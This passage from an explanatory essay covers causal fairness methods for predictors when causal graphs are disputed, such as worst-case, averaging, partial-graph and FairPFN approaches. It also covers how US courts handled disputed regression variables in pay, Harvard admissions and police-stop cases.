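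A different weakness of the worst-case approach is that the most extreme graphs on the list determine the result, however unlikely they are. Suppose a supporter of Graph 1 adds a graph in which A raises scores by two points and a hidden cause lowers group 1's scores by one. This graph fits the data as well as the others. Among predictors that give the test score full weight, the one with the smallest worst-case violation is now the Graph 1 predictor instead of the compromise, even if nobody believes the added graph. Averaging is less vulnerable, because an implausible graph would get little weight. The parties could also vote on which graphs to include before anyone trains a predictor.

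A compromise is to require success under most of the graphs. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the worst-case approach for a related problem, finding an action that would reverse a person's rejection. In its example, a mortgage applicant can save more or pay off debt, but the data don't show which of these affects the other. The cheapest action under each graph fails under the other, while a slightly more expensive action that changes both savings and debt works under either graph.

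An action that passes under every graph doesn't always exist. In simulations with 20 equally weighted graphs, Li and colleagues found one for 341 of 1,000 people. Requiring an action to pass under only 80% of the graphs raised this to 436 people, but the number whose action really worked fell from 251 to 184, because the true graph could be among the four the method ignored. In a loan simulation with eight graphs and fewer permitted actions, requiring half the graphs instead of all of them raised the number of people with an action from 19 to 202, and more of the actions really worked. So relaxing the requirement can help or hurt, depending on which graphs fail and which actions people can take.

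In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) take averaging much further by training a neural network on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each model they generated a biased outcome, then deleted the arrows out of the protected attribute to generate a fair one. The network learned to predict the fair outcome from the biased data. On a real dataset, its predictions approximate an average over the causal models that could have produced the data, so the user doesn't have to draw a graph. Robertson and colleagues report that the network removes the attribute's effects well in both artificial and real examples.

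But this doesn't avoid the dispute. The weight on each causal model depends on its prior probability and on how well it fits the data. Ana's and Ben's graphs fit equally well, so any difference in their weights must come from the prior. In all the training models, nothing affects the protected attribute and no hidden cause links it to other variables. Graph 2 therefore has a prior probability of zero, and the network would treat the whole gap in scores as an effect of A, so the user has adopted a position close to Graph 1 without realizing it.

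Other methods guard against a range of possibilities instead of a list. Schröder and colleagues train for the worst hidden cause within a chosen limit. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* groups variables into clusters to train predictors when only part of the graph is known. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) combines causal models and individual fairness with distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a predictor for the least favourable data within some distance of the observed data. Robustness to different data wouldn't by itself settle Ana and Ben's dispute, because their three graphs imply exactly the same data.

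### When everyone agrees on the graph

Even when everyone agrees on the graph, a fair predictor may not be useful. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues simulate 100,000 college applicants. In their simulation, race affects educational opportunities, opportunities affect preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and the test score. They prove that counterfactual fairness requires this college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score.

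The argument starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it equals the maximum. If any score was possible, everyone in the other group must therefore have the maximum chance too, and repeating the argument from that group shows the same for everyone else. Silva's variant of Graph 1 meets the same condition. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, it could select by age but still not by test score.

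Their other main theorem covers cases where some selection is possible. For almost every distribution of applicants that meets some mild conditions, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is Pareto dominated. In the college example, another policy would produce both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. They prove the same for two criteria that compare applicants by how well each would do if admitted. They suggest dropping these constraints and including the value of diversity in the college's objective.

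The rule that forces equal chances has an exception when changing race shifts everyone's score by the same known amount. This happens to Ana and Ben under Graph 1, so an employer can still use E − A. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores by different amounts.

Ana and Ben's fair predictors aren't dominated either. Suppose an employer with a fixed number of jobs wants high ratings and adds a bonus of λ points for members of group 0. The employer would rank applicants by

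E + 0.5A + λ(1 − A),

which gives the same order as the Graph 1 predictor if λ is 1.5, the compromise if λ is 1, and E + 0.25 if λ is 0.5. An employer could therefore reach any of these rankings without mentioning a causal graph. But the graph gave a reason for choosing a particular correction, and without it the employer needs some other reason to choose 1.5 over 0.5.

Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions addresses part of this criticism. A college can make fair predictions of first-year grades and then also pursue diversity when deciding whom to admit, for example by setting a minimum intake from some background. But this doesn't restore the information in the test score, because the argument about averages applies to predictions as much as to admission probabilities.

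Approximate fairness is a better answer to that problem. If the rule allows small changes, or occasional large ones, the prediction can depend on the test score even when a person's counterfactual score is uncertain. So Russell and colleagues' relaxation is useful even to people who agree on one graph.

Others have changed the definition of fairness. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the result about dominated policies and proposes a different measure, under which many undominated policies count as perfectly fair. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, require only that people who would benefit equally from a decision have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. They prove that a policy with the best possible outcomes can satisfy this rule.

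That requirement can leave large gaps between groups. In Plečko and Bareinboim's example, doctors give surgery to the cancer patients who would benefit most, and treat 75% of men and 25% of women because the men's illness tends to be more severe. If some of that difference came from discrimination, the doctors might want to correct for it. Plečko and Bareinboim's stronger version of the rule does this, but to apply it the doctors must say which causal paths from sex to benefit are unfair.

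## Which inputs are safe when only part of the graph is agreed?

Russell and colleagues' method needs a complete causal model from every party. Often people agree on some arrows and leave the rest open, or the data determine the direction of some arrows but not others. A predictor can still be exactly fair if it uses only variables that are non-descendants of the protected attribute in every graph that remains possible.

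### Sorting the variables

Here is another constructed example. A lender wants to treat disabled applicants fairly. It records whether each applicant has a disability, their type of job (manual or office), home region, weekly working hours and number of children. The data support this partially directed graph, which stands for every causal graph with the same independences:

region — job type — disability → hours ← children

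The data fix the two arrows because hours is a collider. Each of the two plain lines can point either way. Heavy work disables some people, and a disability can limit which jobs employers offer. People may take the jobs their region has, or move to a region for a job. But the data rule out a collider at job type, so the lines can't both point into it, and three graphs remain.

| Left-hand part of the graph | Descendants of disability |
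| --- | --- |
| region → job type → disability | hours |
| region ← job type → disability | hours |
| region ← job type ← disability | hours, job type, region |

Zuo and colleagues (2022) sort variables into three kinds. Hours is a definite descendant of disability because it is a descendant in every graph. Children is a definite non-descendant, and job type and region are possible descendants.

Listing every graph is impractical when the class is large, so the test for classifying a variable T uses only the partially directed graph. It is based on the first variable after A on each path from A to T that never runs against an arrow and has no shortcuts. A shortcut is a link between two variables that aren't next to each other on the path.

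- If there are no such paths, T is a definite non-descendant.
- If A has an arrow to any of these first variables, T is a definite descendant.
- If A has only plain lines to them, T is a definite descendant when at least two of them have no link to each other. Otherwise it is a possible descendant.

The last rule is less obvious. Suppose plain lines join disability to job type and to savings. Job type and savings aren't linked to each other, but each affects a credit score. If both lines pointed into disability, they would form a new collider, which isn't allowed. At least one must therefore point away from disability, so the credit score is a definite descendant of disability even though nobody knows which route the effect takes.

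### A strict rule and a relaxed rule

Zuo and colleagues give two rules for choosing inputs. The strict rule uses only definite non-descendants of disability, so the lender could use only the number of children. The relaxed rule adds possible descendants, which here are job type and region. The strict predictor is fair under all three graphs, but the relaxed one is generally unfair if disability affects job type.

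They compared the rules on 100 random graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows, using linear equations.

| Inputs | Average violation | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| Everything except A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Relaxed rule | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| All non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
| Strict rule | 0 | 1.137 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from giving up descendants, which a modeller who knew the true graph would also have to do. Not knowing the graph raises the error only from 1.065 to 1.137. The relaxed rule's violations have a low average but a standard deviation of 0.123, more than five times that average, so the rule was probably harmless in most of the graphs and clearly unfair in a few.

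The strict rule's safety depends on the accuracy of the graph it starts from. Its violation was guaranteed to be zero in Zuo and colleagues' comparison because they derived each partially directed graph from the true one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, ran a similar comparison with graphs that the PC algorithm had learned from data. On graphs of the same size, the strict rule's violation was 0.128, compared with 0.195 for a predictor that used every input.

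### When nothing affects the protected attribute

Zuo and colleagues also prove that if nothing in the graph affects A, every variable is either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not one. The modeller can then choose the same inputs as someone who knew the whole graph.

This is because, as in the smoking and bronchitis example, a later link pointing back towards A would create a new collider once the first arrow points away from A.

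The assumption that no other recorded variable affects A is reasonable for race at birth or birth sex, but much less so for disability. If the lender makes this assumption for disability, only the third graph remains possible, and job type and region become definite descendants. If heavy work does disable people, the lender has excluded two inputs it could have used.

The theorem doesn't settle Ana and Ben's dispute either. Zuo and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes, so if nothing affects A, the test score must be a descendant of A. That excludes Graph 2 by assumption. Graph 3 has the same arrows as Graph 1, so the employer can't determine whether the path through the score is acceptable by sorting the variables.

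They also tried the method on the mathematics grades of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the protected attribute. The learned graph had four descendants of sex: study time, going out with friends, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. Leaving out sex and these four raised the prediction error only from 3.490 to 3.509, while the violation fell from 0.761 to zero. The zero violation is not independent evidence of fairness, because they simulated the students' counterfactuals from the same graph they had used to choose the inputs. Someone who thinks sex also affects how much help families give with schoolwork would want to drop more inputs.

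### Keeping every input

Sometimes the strict rule leaves no inputs to predict from. In their 2024 paper, Zuo and colleagues used data on 32,581 borrowers with age as the protected attribute, and every other variable in the graph was a descendant of age. They therefore kept all the inputs and limited how much age could affect the prediction.

Their criterion is interventional fairness. Imagine giving everyone in the population the attribute value a, then giving everyone a′. The predictions should have the same distribution both times:

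P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′)).

The modeller can also hold chosen variables fixed, such as physical strength for a construction job, if their influence is acceptable. This criterion is weaker than counterfactual fairness. Loftus and colleagues describe a predictor that approves half of each group but would reverse each person's decision if their group changed. It satisfies this criterion but violates counterfactual fairness.

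Training minimises

average prediction error + λ × distance between the two distributions.

If no variable is held fixed and no plain line touches A, the data determine that distance, because the direct causes of A are known and any difference between groups with the same values of those causes is due to A. If a plain line touches A, Zuo and colleagues direct such lines in every valid way and average the violations. In simulations, some values of λ kept the violation close to the strict rule's and the error close to the unconstrained predictor's. But, as with other averages over graphs, the average can be small even when the violation under one graph is large.

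Li and colleagues train against the worst case instead. They list every possible set of direct causes of A, estimate the effect of A on the predictions using each set, and penalise the largest violation. This takes much less computation than listing graphs, because it requires only the links that touch A. In the lender's case, there are only two possibilities: job type is the only direct cause of disability, or disability has no direct causes.

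A linear predictor shows what this achieves. Leave region and children aside, and let

Ŷ = p × office job + q × disability + s × hours.

Suppose disability reduces working hours by 5, and 40% of disabled people have office jobs compared with 70% of others. If job type affects disability, then disability changes the average prediction by q − 5s. If disability affects job type, the change is q − 5s − 0.3p. Both are zero only if p = 0 and q = 5s. So at zero tolerance the lender still can't use job type, but it can use hours, which the strict rule forbids, if it adds a five-hour correction for disabled applicants. This works because disability has the same effect on hours in both graphs. In general, zero tolerance improves on the strict rule only by letting the lender use undisputed descendants, and the lender has to tolerate some violation to use disputed ones.

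Li and colleagues report good results on real data, but the figures are hard to interpret. On COMPAS, their predictor had an error of 0.219 and a fairness violation of 0.179, compared with 0.256 and 0.273 for an unconstrained predictor that used every input. A fairness constraint shouldn't normally improve accuracy, so the unconstrained predictor was probably a weaker or less well-tuned model. On Adult, the 2024 averaging method had a slightly lower violation than the worst-case method (0.155 against 0.171).

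The list of possible causes is also unreliable when an algorithm learns the graph from data. In simulations, recall for the adjustment sets was only about 0.27, rising to 0.40 when the researchers supplied half the true arrows. If the list is incomplete, a worst case calculated over it may not cover the true graph.

### Bounds on individual counterfactuals

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply the worst-case approach to counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*. They ask how the prediction for a person or subgroup with given features would change if A changed. The only part of the graph that affects the answer is which of those features are descendants of A. The lender's three graphs give only two sets of descendants, so two calculations cover all three.

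The method has three steps:

1. Use independence tests on the links around A to find its definite and possible descendants.
2. Calculate the counterfactual prediction for each combination of possible descendants, and take the highest and lowest results as bounds.
3. Take an ordinary classifier and change some of its decisions at random. Choose the probabilities so that there are as few errors as possible while the worst-case violation stays below a limit, by default 0.05.

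Step 2 includes combinations that none of the three graphs allows, so the bounds can be wider than necessary. If the lender knows an applicant's job type and region, for example, then in one of the four combinations region is a descendant of disability and job type is not. Under step 3, two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, which some people would consider unfair in itself.

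In a simulated dataset with 20 variables, the bounds contained the true violation for all four subgroups tested. For one subgroup, the true violation was 0.186 and the bounds were 0.173 and 0.446. For the other three, the bounds included zero, so they couldn't show which group the classifier favoured.

On real data, Su and colleagues compared the methods as follows. The protected attribute is race for COMPAS and sex for Adult.

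| Method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS violation | Adult accuracy | Adult violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All inputs, no constraint | 0.683 | 0.232 | 0.787 | 0.193 |
| Strict rule | 0.631 | 0.188 | 0.704 | 0.097 |
| Relaxed rule | 0.632 | 0.203 | 0.712 | 0.116 |
| Average over directions (2024) | 0.664 | 0.137 | 0.772 | 0.143 |
| Worst case over direct causes | 0.665 | 0.146 | 0.770 | 0.148 |
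| Worst case over descendants | 0.652 | 0.048 | 0.753 | 0.043 |
| Non-descendants in the "true" graph | 0.614 | 0 | 0.685 | 0 |

On both datasets, the new method is more accurate than the strict rule and has a much lower violation. But nobody knows the true graph for either dataset, so Su and colleagues learned a partially directed graph with the PC algorithm and treated a random member of its class as the true graph. The violations therefore measure how the methods perform if the learned class is right and there are no hidden causes, not how fairly any of these predictors treats real defendants.

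The strict rule's score of 0.188 is also puzzling. If the "true" graph belongs to the class that the rule used, every definite non-descendant is a non-descendant in it, so the violation must be zero. The strict rule's accuracy is also higher than expected. The predictor in the last row uses every true non-descendant, so apart from noise it should predict at least as well as the strict rule, yet it does worse on both datasets. The strict predictor was probably using some variables that are descendants in the "true" graph, perhaps because the researchers had learned its graph from a different sample. The comparison may therefore reflect errors in the learned graph more than a weakness in the rule. The two 2024 methods are also at a disadvantage because they are designed for the weaker, population-level criterion.

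Su and colleagues deleted any arrow that the PC algorithm drew into race or sex, reasoning that other recorded features can't affect them. This choice affects which inputs count as safe. If the algorithm draws an arrow from prior offences to race, reversing it would make prior offences a descendant of race, whereas deleting it can make prior offences a non-descendant, and so a safe input, even though the two are correlated.

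### Agreeing on groups of variables

People who disagree about individual arrows may still agree on how larger groups of variables are connected. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, a February 2026 paper by Yoichi Chikahara, uses the example of hiring for physically demanding jobs, with four groups of variables: gender and nationality, physical test scores, medical results, and education. The modeller needs only a graph over these groups and can leave the arrows inside each one unknown. Learning this smaller graph also takes fewer independence tests, which leaves fewer chances for error.

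Chikahara's algorithm lists the groups of variables that could be direct causes of the protected group, adds other groups where necessary, and trains the model to reduce the largest violation of interventional fairness across the resulting sets. If the group-level graph is too coarse to show what to adjust for, the algorithm splits some groups into single variables and tries again.

On the German credit dataset, the group method had a violation of 0.065, compared with 0.082 for Zuo and colleagues' averaging method and 0.151 for Li and colleagues' worst-case method. All three had similar accuracy. On Adult, the violations were 0.014, 0.015 and 0.015, which is no real difference given standard deviations of about 0.01. These scores rely on causal graphs from earlier papers, so any dispute about those graphs also applies to the scores.

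The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the groups don't form a loop. Groups can form a loop even when the underlying graph has none. For example, if childhood illness affects schooling and schooling affects adult health, putting both health variables in one group and schooling in another creates a loop.

Plečko and Bareinboim simplify further with what they call the standard fairness model. It has four groups: the protected attribute A, the outcome, the mediators, and the "confounders", which are variables that may correlate with A but aren't affected by it. For COMPAS, the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the severity of the charge, and the confounders are age and sex. The modeller only has to sort the variables into these groups and judge whether hidden causes connect any of the groups.

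With ten variables, including A and the outcome, there are only 256 ways to sort the other eight into two groups. If the parties disagree about three of those eight, an institution can build a predictor for each of the eight possible sortings and compare them.

This model can also represent Graph 2, which the methods based on partially directed graphs exclude. The test score is a mediator in Graph 1 and belongs with the confounders in Graph 2. The model is less suited to a mixture of the two graphs, in which A causes part of the gap and a hidden cause produces the rest. The score is then a mediator that shares a hidden cause with A, which the usual version of the model assumes does not happen.

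The dispute is now about which group a variable belongs in, and it can matter just as much. In Binkytė and colleagues' COMPAS results, moving age from mediator to confounder reversed the sign of the estimated indirect discrimination. *Mind the Gap* (2024) gives zip code as an example of a confounder, a variable that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but anyone who thinks that race affects where people can live would call it a mediator.

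*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) suggests treating every doubtful variable as a mediator, as a rough worst case. This guards against overlooking an effect of A. It is cautious if the modeller then drops the mediators, but not if the modeller adjusts them, because the adjustment may correct for an effect that doesn't exist. For example, treating Ana and Ben's test score as a mediator and adjusting it gives 0.75 + (E − A), which is as unfair under Graph 2 as E + 0.25 is under Graph 1.

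### Training on simulated causal worlds

FairPFN, the neural network that averages over simulated causal models, does not require agreement on arrows or groups. The user supplies a dataset and says which column is the protected attribute.

Robertson and colleagues made each simulated world from a small random neural network with many of its connections removed. The protected attribute is one of the network's inputs, the recorded features come from its inner layers, and the outcome comes from its last layer. FairPFN took about three days to train on these worlds with one graphics card, and it needs no further training for a new dataset.

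A FairPFN user still accepts several assumptions without stating them. The method assumes that nothing causes the protected attribute and that no hidden cause links it to other variables. It allows only one protected attribute, and both that attribute and the outcome must be binary. It also treats every path from the attribute to the outcome as unfair, so the user can't allow some paths as fair.

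Robertson and colleagues report that FairPFN reverts to behaving like an ordinary classifier when something affects the attribute. People who believe Graph 2 can't rely on this for protection, because Ana's and Ben's graphs imply identical data, and nothing in that data can trigger the reversion under one graph but not the other. When FairPFN does revert, the institution gets uncorrected predictions from a model it believes is fair.

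In tests on 600 simulated datasets, the effect of A on FairPFN's predictions stayed within about 0.2 in either direction, and the largest errors were mostly in datasets with fewer than 250 people. A simpler method did better than FairPFN when A affected the outcome only directly. It averages an ordinary model's predictions over both values of A and keeps the other inputs unchanged. In Ana and Ben's case, this gives E + 0.25.

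On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. To measure this, Robertson and colleagues had to assume a causal graph for each dataset. They called these graphs widely agreed in their 2024 workshop paper, but other researchers have drawn quite different ones for Adult. Adult also had little effect to remove, as they reported in 2024 that race had an effect of only 0.03 on an ordinary model's predictions. Despite the small average effect, switching race changed some people's Adult predictions by nearly 0.2, enough to reverse a decision near the cutoff. In the law school data, removing the influence of race made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex.

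Training on simulated causal models doesn't by itself make such a network fair. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) tested TabPFN, the general-purpose network whose design FairPFN adapts. TabPFN also learns from simulated causal models, but it isn't trained on fair outcomes. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but its gains in fairness were moderate and inconsistent. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) adds that these networks get worse when the people they are applied to differ from those in the dataset. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead trains a similar network towards equal outcomes across groups, which avoids simulating counterfactuals but suits some causal graphs better than others.

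FairPFN also can't use the arrows that the parties agree on. If everyone accepts that disability reduces working hours and has no effect on the number of children, the lender can't enter that knowledge. Robertson and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a later version could take known arrows as an extra input.

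## How have courts handled disputed variables?

American judges have heard versions of Ana and Ben's dispute for decades, usually as arguments about regression and rarely with a causal graph. One side's expert adds a variable to the model, and the gap between two groups shrinks or disappears. The other side's expert replies that discrimination shaped that variable and removes it. The best-known disputes concern human decisions about pay, admissions and policing rather than deployed predictors, but the experts disagree about the same kinds of causal links.

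### Academic rank and professors' pay

Suppose a university pays every full professor $120,000 and all its other academics $90,000. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women are full professors, men earn $108,000 on average and women earn $102,000. A regression of pay on sex alone gives a gap of $6,000, and adding rank reduces it to zero.

Whether rank belongs in the regression depends on how the university promotes people. If promotions were fair, discrimination accounts for none of the $6,000. If fair promotion would have made 60% of the women full professors, it accounts for all of it. If the figure would have been 50%, discrimination accounts for $3,000, which neither regression gives. Lawyers call a variable like rank "tainted" when the employer's own discrimination may have influenced it.

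The Supreme Court set the basic rule on missing variables in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service had separate white and Black branches until 1965, and pay gaps persisted after it merged them. The plaintiffs' regressions included race, education, job title and length of service, and estimated that Black employees earned $331 a year less than comparable white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. A lower court had rejected this evidence because the regressions left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that a regression that covers the major factors can help prove discrimination, and that a missing variable normally affects how much weight the evidence deserves, not whether a court may hear it. The plaintiffs had to show that discrimination was more likely than not, a much lower standard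 than scientific certainty.

The Court also refused to excuse pay gaps that began before the law applied to the Extension Service, because the employer was still paying people less. In causal graph terms, a path through the same employer's earlier discrimination is not permitted.

Two years later, in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University*, a federal appeals court read *Bazemore* to mean that an employer who objects to a regression for omitting a variable must show that including it would weaken the evidence of a pay gap, not just point out that it is missing.

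In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), women on the faculty argued that their pay regressions should leave out academic rank because the university controlled it. The trial judge looked at how the university had assigned ranks and promoted people, wasn't persuaded that it had discriminated in doing so, and concluded that rank belonged in the model. The appeals court agreed. In practice, the women had to prove that discrimination had affected rank before they could leave it out. This is hard to prove because the obvious test is another regression, of rank on qualifications and experience, and the employer can object that this regression also omits a relevant variable.

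Sometimes the employer defends a regression with a missing variable. Virginia Commonwealth University studied its own salaries, adjusting for rank and experience but not for performance. It gave women raises because of the gap it found, and male professors sued. In *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (1996), an appeals court held that the missing variables might be important enough to undermine the study, so the university couldn't win without a trial.

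Who bears the burden of proof depends on the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, employees must ultimately persuade the court that their employer discriminated. Under the Equal Pay Act, once a woman shows that a man earns more for equal work, the employer must prove that something other than sex explains the difference. The same uncertainty about a variable can therefore count against the employee under Title VII and against the employer under the Equal Pay Act.

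### Harvard's personal rating

The most thorough courtroom argument about a disputed variable came in a college admissions case. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014, claiming in part that the college discriminated against Asian American applicants.

Harvard's admissions officers rate applicants on academics, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities, with 1 as the best score. The personal rating covers traits like character, leadership, self-confidence and grit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) heard that more than 60% of Asian American applicants got an academic rating of 1 or 2, compared with 46% of white applicants. For the personal rating, 18% of Asian American applicants and 22.6% of white applicants got a 1 or 2. Alumni who interviewed applicants gave the two groups strong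 personal ratings about equally often.

SFFA's expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, left the personal rating out of his admissions model because he thought race affected it. He supported this with a second model, which predicted the rating from grades, test scores, family background, recommendations and the other ratings. According to that model, a typical Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong personal rating and would have had a 21.6% chance if race made no difference. In his *Rebuttal Expert Report of Peter S. Arcidiacono* (2018), he also cited Black and Hispanic applicants' higher ratings as a sign that race influenced the rating.

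Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, included the rating in his model. He argued that Harvard considers personal qualities in admissions and that nothing else in the data fully captures them. If these qualities correlate with race, a model without the rating will attribute their influence to race. A group of economics professors supported him in a *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020), arguing that Arcidiacono had no compelling evidence that race determined the ratings.

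Both experts accepted that race and the rating were correlated. Arcidiacono thought much of the correlation came from race affecting the rating, while Card thought it came from other influences on the rating. If Arcidiacono was right, including the rating in the analysis would hide discrimination, and if Card was right, leaving it out would create the appearance of discrimination.

### The estimates with and without it

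The judge found both models defensible but preferred most of Card's choices. She used his model with one of Arcidiacono's additions, which let the effect of race differ between disadvantaged applicants and others. She looked at the results with and without the personal rating. The table compares these results with later estimates from *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022).

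| Model | Personal rating included | Personal rating left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's preferred model | Slight penalty for Asian Americans, not statistically significant | Statistically significant penalty, well below 1 percentage point |
| Arcidiacono and colleagues' preferred approach | More than half of the penalty remains | Penalty of about 1 percentage point |

The two rows differ partly because they cover different people. Harvard gives large preferences to recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on special lists that its deans and directors keep. These applicants made up about 30% of those admitted. Arcidiacono left them out because he saw no discrimination among them, so including them would dilute any penalty that other applicants faced. The judge thought that removing the groups least likely to face discrimination would distort the result. This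 dispute over whom to include mattered alongside the personal rating.

The experts also disagreed about using parents' occupations. In his report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2018), Card sorted the occupations into 24 categories. Arcidiacono objected that the records changed implausibly from year to year. For example, many parents whom Harvard recorded in low-skill jobs for one class would probably have counted as self-employed for the next. The judge kept the variable because Card modelled each year separately and nobody had shown that the data were unreliable within a year.

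Arcidiacono reported that Card's finding depended on several such choices, not only on including the personal rating. When he pooled the years and removed the applicants with special preferences, he found a statistically significant penalty if he also dropped the personal rating, dropped parents' occupations, or let the effect of disadvantage vary by race.

The judge called the estimated effect slight, but whether it is slight depends on what it is compared with. Harvard admitted only about 5.5% of applicants without special preferences, so a penalty of 1 percentage point would be a large share of a typical applicant's chance of admission. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate that typical Asian American applicants would have been admitted 19% more often if Harvard had treated them as white.

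### How the judge dealt with the arrow

The judge began with the textbook rule that a regression should generally leave out variables that race affects. Harvard had offered no competing model of the personal rating, so she also accepted that race and the rating had a statistically significant relationship under any reasonable set of controls. But she doubted that the admissions officers' treatment of race explained most of that relationship.

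She gave three reasons. The officers had testified convincingly that they didn't use race when assigning the rating. Arcidiacono's model couldn't include what applicants wrote in their essays. And high school teachers and counsellors had written weaker recommendations for Asian Americans than for white applicants with similar academic records. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants had very strong recommendations, compared with about 37% of Asian Americans.

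The first reason is weaker than the other two. Officers can honestly report that they didn't knowingly use race, but their reports are weak evidence about bias they didn't notice. The judge thought unconscious bias might have slightly lowered Asian Americans' ratings, and that some officers might have subconsciously raised the ratings of Black and Hispanic applicants. She concluded only that most of the gap between white and Asian American applicants probably had other causes, and she said nobody had fully explained it.

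In a footnote, the district court defined race as causing the rating "directly" only if the cause was inside Harvard's admissions process. If a teacher's bias led to a weak recommendation, and that led to a low rating, Harvard was not responsible.

This definition settles much of the dispute because it determines what the race node stands for. If the node means race since birth, the rating is probably a descendant of it, because race can affect how teachers see a student. If it means the race that an admissions officer perceives when reading a finished application, the recommendations are already fixed, and the only question is whether the officer would have rated the same file differently had they perceived a different race. The judge asked that question. An applicant who thinks a college should correct for biased recommendations would use the first meaning, and could accept all of the judge's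 factual findings while still calling the rating unfair.

### The appeal

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020), the First Circuit appeals court upheld the lower court's ruling and agreed that the choice of model depended on whether race influenced the personal rating or was merely correlated with it.

The appeals court also compared the personal rating with the academic rating. Asian Americans got better academic ratings than Arcidiacono's controls would predict, yet he kept that rating in his model and attributed the difference to unobserved strengths. Harvard's supporters could explain the gap in personal ratings the same way. This is a good argument against inferring bias from an unexplained gap alone. But it doesn't show that the two ratings have the same causes, and the trial judge had acknowledged that bias might have raised Asian Americans' academic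 ratings and lowered their personal ratings.

Card also argued that Arcidiacono's model of the personal rating fitted the data poorly, while Arcidiacono said that the fit was excellent by the standards of the academic literature. The appeals court treated poor fit as evidence of missing variables, though not as a sufficient reason to reject the model. Fit alone can't show whether a model estimates the effect of race correctly. The estimate can be right even if the model misses most of what determines a rating, provided that what it misses is unrelated to race, and it can be wrong even if the model fits well, when the little that it misses is closely related to race.

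The appeals judges asked whether the trial judge had clearly erred and held that she hadn't. They didn't choose a graph themselves. But they overstated her finding when they wrote that race was correlated with the rating "but not influenced by it". She had said only that officers' bias probably didn't explain most of the gap.

Because Harvard openly considered race in admissions, the courts required it to justify its programme. The appeals court held that Harvard had also met its burden of disproving intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. The trial judge added that SFFA would have lost even if it had been required to prove discrimination, as plaintiffs ordinarily must.

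### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 without needing to decide whether the personal rating belonged in the regression. Both sides agreed that Harvard used race in its decisions, so the causal arrow from race to admission that the Court ruled on was not in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* (2023) gives the majority's three main grounds: Harvard and the University of North Carolina had no measurable objectives for their use of race, used it in ways that disadvantaged some applicants and stereotyped others, and had no end point in mind.

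The ruling covers Harvard, a private university, because it takes federal money. *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024) explains that Title VI of the Civil Rights Act holds such institutions to the same constitutional standard as public ones. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they judge the applicant's experience and not race itself.

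This affects the choice between Ana's and Ben's predictors. The Graph 1 predictor, 0.75 + (E − A), subtracts a point from everyone in one group to correct for an advantage that arose before they applied. If A were race and the employer were a college, that would be very hard to defend after 2023, even if everyone agreed that Graph 1 was true. The Congressional Research Service notes that a college may still be able to use race to remedy its own past discrimination, but not discrimination in society generally. So American law, like the trial judge's footnote, distinguishes between paths an institution created and paths that began elsewhere.

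### Police stops

In policing, the disputed variable is often the stop. *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) concerned 4.4 million stops by New York police. The plaintiffs' expert compared the stops in each area with its population and crime rate. The city's experts compared the race of the people stopped with the race of suspects in crime reports, which made the racial gap look justified. The judge rejected the city's comparison because about 88% of the stops had led to neither an arrest nor a summons, and she saw no reason to assume that innocent people in an area have the same racial makeup as its criminal suspects.

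That case was about whom the police stop. Studies of what happens after a stop, such as whether officers use force, usually rely on records that include only people the police stopped. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) argues that these studies can hide discrimination if race affected whom the police stopped.

In an invented example, officers see 500 white people and 500 Black people. In each group, 100 are doing something seriously suspicious and 400 are doing something minor. The officers stop everyone whose behaviour is seriously suspicious, but for minor behaviour they stop 20 white people and all 400 Black people.

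| | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Serious stops with force | 40 | 50 |
| Minor stops | 20 | 400 |
| Minor stops with force | 1 | 40 |
| Share of all stops with force | 34% | 18% |

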